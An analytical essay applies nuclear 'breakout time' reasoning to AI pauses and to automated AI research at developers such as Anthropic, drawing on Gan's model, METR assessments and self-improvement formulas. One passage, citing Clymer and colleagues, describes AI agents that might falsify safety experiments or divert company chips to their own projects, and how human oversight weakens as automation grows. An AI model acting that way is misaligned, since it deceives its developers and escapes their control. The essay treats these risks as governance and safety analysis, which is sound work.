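The requirement for safety research makes the pause less likely to end in catastrophe. Governments therefore gain more from honouring the pause, so they are less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. Gan estimates that monitoring could cost up to 27% more before this advantage disappeared.

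The last row matters most for a real agreement. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and the countries need about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter it. If monitoring cost half as much as assumed, such a pause could start, but Gan's formula implies it would last only about five months.

In Gan's main example, the follower is very weak. It gets 81% of its progress by borrowing, and its own research amounts to what the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. If borrowing provided only 41% of its progress, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months, and the pause could hold for just 2.5 months. To apply the model to China, the United States would therefore need to know how much of China's progress comes from its own research, which is hard to measure from outside. Gan chose the 81% figure because it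 makes his other assumptions fit together, and did not measure it.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

Gan's starting figure of 12 months is an assumption. He takes it and the follower's six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and forecasts of AI progress. His model shows how the 12 months would shrink if computing power grew as he assumes, but it can't show whether 12 months was the right starting figure. Breakout estimates for Iran also rested on assumptions, but analysts could check them against years of inspection data.

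Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he presents the dates as illustrations. The dates are also sensitive to how dangerous AI is. His game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 10% if both pause, but the scenario behind his technical assumptions implies about 80% for a race. At that risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would do better to keep waiting than to resume, so its threat to resume would not be believable and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating.

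The threat becomes believable after about six months, because safety research makes a race less deadly. The pause can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If Gan instead assumes that unrestrained development carries a 25% risk, a pause is worth less to both countries and can hold for only 0.1 months at his main monitoring cost. Treaty negotiators therefore shouldn't rely on the figure of month 18.9 from the main example.

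The model also makes a breakout matter more than it otherwise would. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the follower would pull ahead of the paused leader. But it would then have nobody to copy, and its own research would be slow. The leader would resume and still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Gan acknowledges that a breakout in the main example is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it before its rival recovered.

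Under Gan's definition, deterrence works if monitoring makes cheating a bad bet, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. If both countries spent on monitoring everything they stood to gain from the pause, the chance of catching a cheat in time would start at only about 49% and fall from there.

Gan's approach therefore suits governments that calculate as his model expects, but it would do little to reassure MIRI. Scher and colleagues say that a breakout to superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms humans) "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They would want detection to be much closer to certain, and the governments in Gan's model would not pay for that. In his model, the leader responds to a violation by resuming AI development, which is the outcome MIRI wants the treaty to prevent. Scher and colleagues would respond with diplomacy and sanctions, and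 if necessary by disrupting the violator's project, which could take much longer than restarting a development programme.

Gan is the sole author of the working paper, which has not been peer reviewed. He says he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and that he checked the output. The simple formula is easy to verify by hand, but the dates come from his simulations, which nobody appears to have replicated independently.

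If rivals freeze their AI but keep adding chips, a secret programme that starts later will take less time to catch up. This general result is more robust than the dates. Gan still finds it when he makes the rivals more alike, and when he doubles the time AI takes to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. With that slower progress, the pause could hold until month 19.1 instead of 18.9.

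Gan applies breakout time to Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They pause development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only at audited sites. Gan's example begins at an earlier stage of AI development, so his dates don't transfer directly. But the five-year pause is longer than the three-year one he studies, and he thinks its success would depend on cheaper monitoring, faster responses and agreed safety research.

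### Other objections to these agreements

Scher and colleagues argue against the common suggestion that governments could agree to pause later, when the danger is clearer. They say nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so waiting risks going past the point where a pause would work. Waiting would also let more chips spread to more places and give governments time to build secret data centres, which Scher and colleagues think probably don't exist yet on a large scale. This is plausible, but it means accepting the harms of a halt before there is firm evidence of the danger. They estimate that the halt might last decades, and they concede that it would sacrifice useful AI and hurt industry and financial markets.

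Inspections might also expose too much sensitive information. Gan mentions an argument from arms control research that agreements are rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can weaken a country's security. His monitoring cost counts only resources and leaves out this risk, so the real cost may be higher and the pause shorter. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors examine training code and data under supervision at the facility, without removing any storage devices. That would reduce leaks, but they admit that some sensitive information might still get out.

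Critics also worry that a system for tracking chips and monitoring researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, since one to ten people might control it. They add that governments already restrict publication of nuclear research and inspect nuclear facilities, and that the system could include safeguards such as joint international control. Their comparison is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is both likely and controllable by its owners. To a critic who doubts that it is coming soon, the system would definitely expand state power in order to prevent a speculative threat.

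Barnett and Scher say that a halt would also need to withstand domestic political change better than the Iran deal did, but they do not say how. If the United States or China left an AI treaty as Trump left the Iran deal, the other would have to decide whether to continue the halt alone, and a breakout time calculated for a working inspection system would no longer apply.

The proposed limits might be inadequate if AI systems could already automate AI research, and Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before then. A state could use such systems to find more efficient training methods and offset the limits on its chips. Governments would then have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures than those in their draft.

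## What would count as latent capacity in an AI developer?

Research automation means using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. It is the closest thing an AI company has to an enrichment plant. A developer has latent capacity if it has not yet reached a specified dangerous capability but could use its existing chips, models and methods to get there much sooner than human researchers could on their own. Like nuclear latency, this describes what the developer could do, regardless of what it intends.

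The definition does not specify how much automation counts. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, use "automated AI R&D" (research and development) for any use of AI to speed up the work, and "fully automated" for a process that AI systems run from start to finish. Every large developer would count as latent under the first meaning, but none claims to meet the second. The difficult cases lie in between, so outsiders need a way to tell how far a developer has automated its R&D.

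### Why it resembles an enrichment plant

Companies may lawfully automate their own research. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was still asking for legislation to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop more capable ones. Automated research is also commercially useful. A model that writes and tests code for an AI lab can do the same for a bank, and Fist and colleagues count faster economic growth and new cures among the possible benefits of faster AI progress. A company therefore has an ordinary reason to automate research, just as a state with power reactors has an ordinary reason to enrich uranium.

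Automating AI research could shorten the path to several hazards, whereas an enrichment plant shortens the path to one kind of weapon. Fist and colleagues worry that AI could make cyber or biological attacks easier before anyone has prepared defences, that companies could lose control of their models, and that a company whose internal models are far better than the ones it sells could gain power over everyone else. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) explains why useful and dangerous abilities tend to arrive together. For example, Anthropic's Mythos model is good at both attacking and defending computer systems. When researchers trained open models on chemistry answers from a company's safeguarded models, the open models also learned dangerous chemistry.

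Automation also makes research harder to supervise. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers working continuously would produce about a trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, some ten thousand times what 1,000 people could read full-time. Anthropic already uses software for most of the reading. In August 2026 it had about 30,000 agents, AI systems that work with some independence, doing research and engineering at any one time. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company's monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and passed about 50 to people.

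Lermen mainly argues that AI systems doing AI research would improve their own ability to do it. If the rate of improvement is proportional to a system's current research ability C, then dC/dt = kC, and ability grows exponentially. This assumes that slow experiments, limited data or a shortage of new ideas never hold the system back. Fist and colleagues think even full automation might only keep progress on its present trend, because compute (the chips and chip time that developers use) is limited and research has diminishing returns. A developer could therefore have latent capacity, but less than the term suggests.

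### Chips, models and methods

Compute is the part of latent capacity that outsiders can come closest to counting. Lermen cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022. But a developer can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or run experiments, so it can increase its research capacity without buying more chips by serving fewer customers.

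A developer also needs models that can do research. Fist and colleagues divide this ability into software engineering, which includes writing the code for experiments, and "research taste", or choosing experiments worth running. The evidence of progress is clearer for engineering. Outsiders usually can't test the best models, because companies use them internally first. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's recent acceleration came from unreleased models code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

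The third part is methods that the developer hasn't published. Lermen cites an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Combining the two trends gives:

1/T = 1/7 + 1/8

Effective compute, which counts both the number of chips and how well they are used, doubles about every 3.7 months, and better methods account for nearly half of that growth. Better methods help a developer in the way that a stock of enriched uranium helped Iran, by reducing the work still to be done.

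Anthropic guards these methods closely. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said revealing what drives its progress "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mathur reports that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar ones.

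An estimate that leaves out chips, models or methods can be badly wrong. Two companies with identical chips could have very different methods, and someone who stole models and methods would still need chips. Leaving Iran's stock of 3.5% uranium out of the 2014 calculation tripled the country's estimated breakout time. An analyst who looked only at a developer's chips and released models could make a similar mistake.

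### Thresholds that treat research automation as a danger

Large AI developers publish safety policies that say which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. Most of these capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, would cause harm directly. AI research is included because it can lead to other dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy describes the risk as the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models" (quoted in Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*).

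The table paraphrases Anthropic's 2026 threshold, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025:

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve | – |
| OpenAI | A model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | AI research is fully automated: an agent outperforms human research scientists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
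| Google DeepMind | Use of AI has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

Some of these thresholds concern what a model can do, and others concern how fast the developer is making progress. A test could in principle show that a model has crossed a capability threshold before anyone puts it to work. Speed is harder to judge in advance. A company that waited to see several months of progress at five times the old pace would have very powerful models by the time it was sure it had crossed a speed threshold.

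Anthropic avoids some of this delay by counting acceleration that it expects as well as acceleration it has observed, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. In early November 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on its rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what current models had done. In the safety document for its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that the model had not met the threshold, though "this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true because one is about a model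 and the other is about the company.

Anthropic's models may have crossed the company's early-warning threshold months earlier. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's August account of its models, along with a confidential version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also thought the threshold looked crossed.

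Anthropic chose the threshold, decides whether it has been met, and can change it. Its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which METR reviewed, lists an updated threshold for AI research among the policy changes since the previous report. The revised threshold may well be better, but the IAEA did not redefine a significant quantity as Iran's stock grew, and few would have trusted Iran to do so.

### Research automation as a deadline

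In an April 2025 paper, Clymer and colleagues describe two thresholds. A developer reaches the first when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity in software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. It reaches the second when agents could, with little compute or human help, quickly improve AI to the point where it could cause a catastrophe.

"Quickly" here means within about a year, and "catastrophe" means disruption of key government institutions or tens of millions of deaths. The human help could come from a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. "Little" compute means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training, which is a surprisingly loose limit. Almost nobody outside the largest companies could get that much, so a model could cross the threshold and still be of little use to someone who stole it.

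Clymer and colleagues call the arrival of strong research agents a "natural deadline" for preparing safeguards. They argue that when agents do most of the research, people understand less of how the company builds its models, so they are less likely to notice an agent that falsifies a safety experiment or uses the company's chips for its own project. If capabilities also start to improve faster, safety testing and governments fall behind. When the paper appeared, governments mostly examined models only before release. Stolen models could also keep improving in the thief's hands. Most of the safeguards take more than two years to prepare, so a developer that waits for the danger to appear will be too late.

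They want developers to understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models and to be able to detect serious misuse of compute by agents. Before the second threshold, developers should also be ready to tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks and to protect their software from well-funded thieves and from the AI systems themselves.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that no developer may ever reach the second threshold, because software improvements alone may not be fast enough. That weakens the case for the most expensive security, but developers would still have reason to know what their own agents are doing. The larger problem is that this deadline has no date. Clymer and colleagues offer the thresholds as non-binding aids to communication, so a developer can agree with them and still reach them unprepared.

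Anthropic announced that it had met its own, different threshold 19 months after the paper appeared, less than the two years the safeguards were supposed to need. Nearly three weeks later, Mathur reports, Amodei said the company was postponing the next model's initial training from November to January and moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects. He said no incident had prompted this. The company had also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. By the paper's reasoning, a developer should finish this work before it reaches the threshold. But a six-week delay is a real disadvantage in an industry where, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

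### How developers measure it

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, rates research tasks on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. At AL0 no AI is involved. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, choose a solution, then build, test and deploy it with nobody involved. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area of work at AL5.

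Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of AI rating AI and the lack of a standard method across companies. A deeper limitation is that the index measures who does the work and doesn't directly measure how much faster the work goes. If Claude led many small tasks while people still made the few decisions that mattered, the index could rise a lot with little effect on progress.

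Code counts have the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude writes over 80% of the code that the company merges into its software. Writing code is only part of building a model, so such a high share doesn't mean that the whole process is close to fully automated.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted an autonomous "research intern" by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028, according to Lermen. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, Fist and colleagues note. OpenAI has since said it was "making strong progress" towards that goal, according to The Indian Express. Outsiders can't tell from these statements how much of OpenAI's research its systems already do.

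METR measures time horizons independently of the AI companies. It times how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In December 2025 it put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the horizon was 27 minutes at an 80% success rate, and criticises the small number of test tasks. The 80% figure probably matters more to a developer that leaves agents unattended.

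METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of "at least" 16 hours, at the upper limit of what these tests could measure without new tasks. Models with 30-hour and 300-hour horizons could therefore be hard to tell apart. The tests also mostly cover engineering, so they would miss improvements in research taste even if the tasks were longer.

Fist and colleagues rely on Anthropic's own findings as evidence about taste. Over eight months, Anthropic's models rapidly got better at open-ended tasks from its technical staff's work that require thinking of several approaches and choosing among them.

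Fist and colleagues report that in a separate Anthropic project, models worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days and improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given similar time improved it by 23%. The problem had a score the agents could try to raise, so the result fits Lermen's view that AI research advances fastest where progress is easy to score. The result doesn't show whether the models could have found a problem worth working on by themselves.

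### Measuring the speed-up itself

In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey about how much AI helped them. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions poorly. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI speeds research up substantially well before it can do all of it.

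The most thorough measurement so far came in November. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks with access to the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this:

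| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

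METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. On these figures, removing AI would cut Anthropic's pace by 40%, from 2 to about 1.2 times the old rate. Laying off half its researchers might slow it by a similar amount, so Anthropic could already be near the first threshold in Clymer and colleagues' paper. However, their definition concerns productivity in software research, not the pace of model improvement.

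The Indian Express reports that staff who used the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Even if they exaggerated, 12 is much higher than two. They may be reporting how fast they finish tasks that AI does well, while other work or the wait for experiments slows the company down.

Public data don't show the same acceleration. According to Fist and colleagues, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. thezvi writes that the change becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. METR found that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

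### A list of latent developers, or a measured output?

A list of latent developers would be easy to compile but not very informative. Using OpenAI's research intern as the test would produce such a list, since a company either has one or doesn't. Anthropic's threshold is based on measured speed but also gives a yes or no, so it would treat a company moving at twice the old pace the same as one moving at ten times that pace. Fuhrmann and Tkach's dataset has the same problem because it lists Yugoslavia, which had a laboratory, alongside Japan, which has large plants.

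The automation index and the time horizons give more detail, but they measure the workers rather than their output. METR's speed-up comes closest to the output of an enrichment plant. It is the same sort of estimate as a centrifuge's rating, which analysts calculate from the uranium a plant has made. Other analysts can repeat that calculation using IAEA reports, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, and thought publishing the methods would make the risks worse. He may be right, but outsiders then have to rely on METR's judgement.

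Even a perfect measurement of current speed would probably understate latent capacity. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for people to respond. If they never had to wait, they could in principle do up to five times as much in the same hours, provided that the company had the chips. This would require letting them act with less supervision, which a company in a hurry might do. Analysts faced the same question about whether to include Iran's idle centrifuges, but inspectors could count those machines. To estimate an AI developer's latent capacity, an outsider would need to know how many chips it could move to research, how good its best unreleased models are, and how much human checking it would be willing to give up.

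## Could a breakout time be estimated for one AI developer?

An outsider can calculate a breakout time for an AI developer, but on current evidence the answer could be anywhere from about four months to decades. No one appears to have published such a figure for a single company. Gan's model comes closest, but it estimates how long one country would take to catch up with another. The estimate below is therefore new. It applies the structure of the uranium calculation to inputs from published work on AI research. Breakout time here means the time a developer would need to reach a specified capability if it devoted all its research capacity to that goal.

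### The parts of the calculation

| Iran | AI developer |
|---|---|
| One significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235 | A named capability, such as AI that could build its own successor |
| Stock of enriched uranium | The developer's best models, released or not, and its unpublished methods |
| Centrifuge output | How fast the developer makes progress with AI helping |

Enrichment effort has its own unit, the SWU. The closest equivalent here is a month of progress at the unassisted pace, meaning the improvement a developer made in a typical month when people did nearly all the research. The simple calculation is then:

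breakout time = remaining progress ÷ research speed-up

Suppose a developer would need 24 months to reach the named capability without AI assistance. If its AI systems doubled its pace, it would need 12 months, and if they made it ten times as fast, it would need 2.4 months. A developer that already had a strong unreleased model would have less progress left to make, much as Iran had less enriching left to do because it held a stock of uranium already enriched to 3.5%.

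The amount of progress and the speedup must be measured against the same starting pace. On METR's figures, Anthropic moves at about twice its old pace with AI and would move at 1.2 times the old pace without it, so AI makes it 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Twenty-four months of progress at the old pace would take 20 months at today's unassisted pace. Dividing 24 by 2 or 20 by 1.67 gives 12 months, but dividing 24 by 1.67 mixes the two paces and gives more than 14.

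Any estimate of a speed-up also depends on the base period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that three of four measures had accelerated by April, mainly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, estimates that use those years as the base are too high.

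### How far away, and how fast

Nobody can measure the remaining progress directly, but an analyst can estimate it from forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi gives a little under a 50% chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027, and implies that the AI Futures Project's estimate is higher. The end of 2027 is about 13 months away, which at twice the old pace is 26 months of progress. In May 2026 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. That is 25 months away, or 50 months of progress.

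Distances of 24 and 48 months are therefore both defensible, and further acceleration would lengthen both. A forecaster's date has to be converted into remaining progress because it already includes the speed-up the forecaster expects. Treating Clark's 25 months as the remaining progress and then halving it would count the speed-up twice.

Estimates of the speed-up have risen quickly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to thezvi. Anthropic's safety documents gave at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and later 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. Neither figure showed the sustained doubling that Anthropic's safety policy sets as its threshold. METR's 1.9 in November was higher partly because it included unreleased models.

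With 24 months of progress remaining, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 alone gives a breakout time of 8 to 18 months. That range describes Anthropic as it works now, using some of its chips to serve customers and having people check much of what its agents do. The company could presumably go faster in a breakout, but nobody outside it knows by how much.

### When progress accelerates and when it fades

Dividing by a fixed speed-up assumes that AI systems help no more at the end of the breakout than at the start. The models a developer built along the way would probably be better researchers, which would raise the pace. But each improvement may also be harder to find than the last, which would lower it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discusses the usual formula for combining the two effects:

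dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is the efficiency of the developer's algorithms, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and k is a constant. If r is 1, efficiency grows by the same percentage every month. That percentage rises over time if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

Economists calculate r from two numbers, λ and β. When AI systems do the research, algorithms that are 10% more efficient let the same chips run 10% more AI researchers. Twice as many researchers may find less than twice as much, because they duplicate each other's work, and λ (at most 1) measures how much the extra researchers add. The second number, β, measures how much harder new ideas become to find. The formula is r = 1 + λ − β, so progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β.

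On this reasoning, software alone could produce an "intelligence explosion", a runaway improvement in AI, without any new chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines that possibility. Studies of past software progress, including theirs, suggest that it does not sustain itself while people do the research, so an explosion would depend on what AI adds. The formula may understate that contribution, because it counts only extra researchers and leaves out any increase in how capable each one is.

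*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models the revenue from better AI, which pays for more research. In its simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other research sectors. The revenue loop matters less to a breakout lasting months, because a company needs time to spend its revenue on new data centres.

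### How strong the feedback is now

The most careful public attempt to put numbers on this comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They define "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that speeds up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. It happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- **Return to research:** how much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. They use 1, because they estimate that both have tripled each year.
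- **Effect of efficiency on capability:** they use 6.5, measured on Epoch AI's capabilities index.
- **Effect of capability on research effort:** they have almost no direct evidence for this one.

The product exceeds 1 if the third number is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from Claude. Going from no speed-up to a fourfold one over 16 points is a gain of 9% per point, less than the 15% needed, so Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" to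 sustain an acceleration.

They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which strengthens their conclusion. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only 4%. But the threshold is uncertain too. They took the tripling of algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study, and also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year that covers the whole process of building a model. Using ten instead of three, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the 9% figure would be enough and the answer would reverse. This change may go too far, because research inputs have probably grown faster as well.

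The 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues say the return has been rising. Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain with its strongest internal model, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. If the two models were less than about five index points apart, that doubling would imply a return above the 15% threshold. However, the figures came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence.

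Two of the paper's authors wrote in a METR (2026) research note that the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link. They called their calibration "very loose" and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In September he estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI systems did all the research. He returned to the subject in November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's benchmark trend or the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario would predict.

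This is better evidence of what AI can do unsupervised than benchmarks are, because real tasks are messier than test questions. It is weaker evidence about the speed-up, because a company can move faster with good assistants that cannot finish long tasks. People at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assists researchers there and seldom works alone. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, the only company METR assessed, so Naam and METR could both be right about the companies they studied.

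*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a "reproduction number" that compares how strongly AI gains speed up further AI research with how quickly progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, small gains compound from one generation of AI to the next. This compounding can begin before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be fast while the number is below 1. A measured twofold speed-up is therefore not enough to predict whether progress will be faster or slower the next year.

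### Working it with feedback

The 12-month example changes a good deal with the strength of the feedback. The table assumes 24 months of remaining progress, all of it from better software, and that chips and staff stay fixed and doubling research effort doubles the rate of discovery. Feedback at 100% is just strong enough to keep the pace constant.

| Strength of feedback | Starting at 1.3 times the old pace | Starting at 2 times | Starting at 3 times |
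|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (middle of Naam's range) | 54 months | 35 months | 23 months |
| 55% (Cunningham and colleagues) | 31 months | 20 months | 13 months |
| 100% (no change in pace) | 18 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 120% (same, with software improving tenfold a year) | 15 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 160% (hypothetical) | 10 months | 6 months | 4 months |

At 55%, the pace drops by nearly 40% with each 12 months' worth of progress, while at 160% it doubles. The times in the upper rows are probably too long for a real company, since companies keep adding chips. In the last row, each index point makes research about 25% more productive. Nobody has shown that this is happening, but people who expect a very fast takeoff must be assuming something like it.

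With 48 months of remaining progress and a starting speed-up of 2, the breakout time is 22 years in the first row, two years at constant pace and 8 months in the last row. A developer wouldn't leave its chips and staff unchanged for 22 years, so in practice that figure means software feedback alone would not complete the remaining progress.

### Chips, experiments and waiting

A large speed-up in research may speed up AI progress by less, because nearly half of the recent growth in effective compute came from better methods and the rest from more chips. AI researchers cannot make chips arrive sooner in a breakout lasting a few months. If methods contribute half of progress and improve ten times faster, while chips arrive at the old rate, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast. The simple example would then take 4.4 months instead of 2.4.

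Experiments also slow research down, because a researcher usually has to train small models to test an idea. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on work other than final training runs, most of it experiments. Suppose that AI makes people 12 times as fast at half their work, and that the other half, waiting for experiments, takes as long as before. The whole job is then only about 1.85 times as fast, close to what METR measured. The figures of 12 and 2 therefore need not conflict, though this doesn't prove that experiments are the constraint at Anthropic. To reach ten times the old pace, a developer would have to leave less than a tenth of the work at its old speed.

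Agents use chips too. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily AI spending rising from near zero in February to about $600 in late August. OpenAI evidently thinks its agents are worth the chips. But neither figure gives the share of research compute that agents now use, and a share that started very small could still be small after growing 100-fold.

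Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reviews experiments with agents working in parallel. It finds that they get through many problems faster, but that the gains from adding agents shrink quickly on harder problems and may stop. Naam concedes that the data are limited. If he is right, λ is well below the 1 that the table assumes, and breakout would take longer than the table suggests.

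Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. On this view, a developer could make a quick burst of progress and then slow down, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. This could happen if AI speeds up only some parts of building a model, such as making the chip code more efficient. Code that already runs at 50% of the possible efficiency can at most double in efficiency, however many agents work on it.

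Spending gives similar evidence. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog noahpinion, reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found each unit of AI progress has cost more research money than the last, and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The post also gives the opposing view of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous problems in about three years.

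Better methods may also need bigger training runs to work well. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that past algorithmic gains were larger at large scale, so a developer with a fixed number of chips might discover methods it could not fully use. Data could be a limit too. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can make its own training data most easily where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and code. How much progress remains therefore depends on which capability an analyst names. A developer might reach a coding or hacking capability much sooner than one that needs judgement about messy real-world situations.

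Researchers also have to wait for each new model to finish training before they can benefit from it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the "generation time". It shows that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, which seems very unlikely, but that progress can still grow faster than exponentially.

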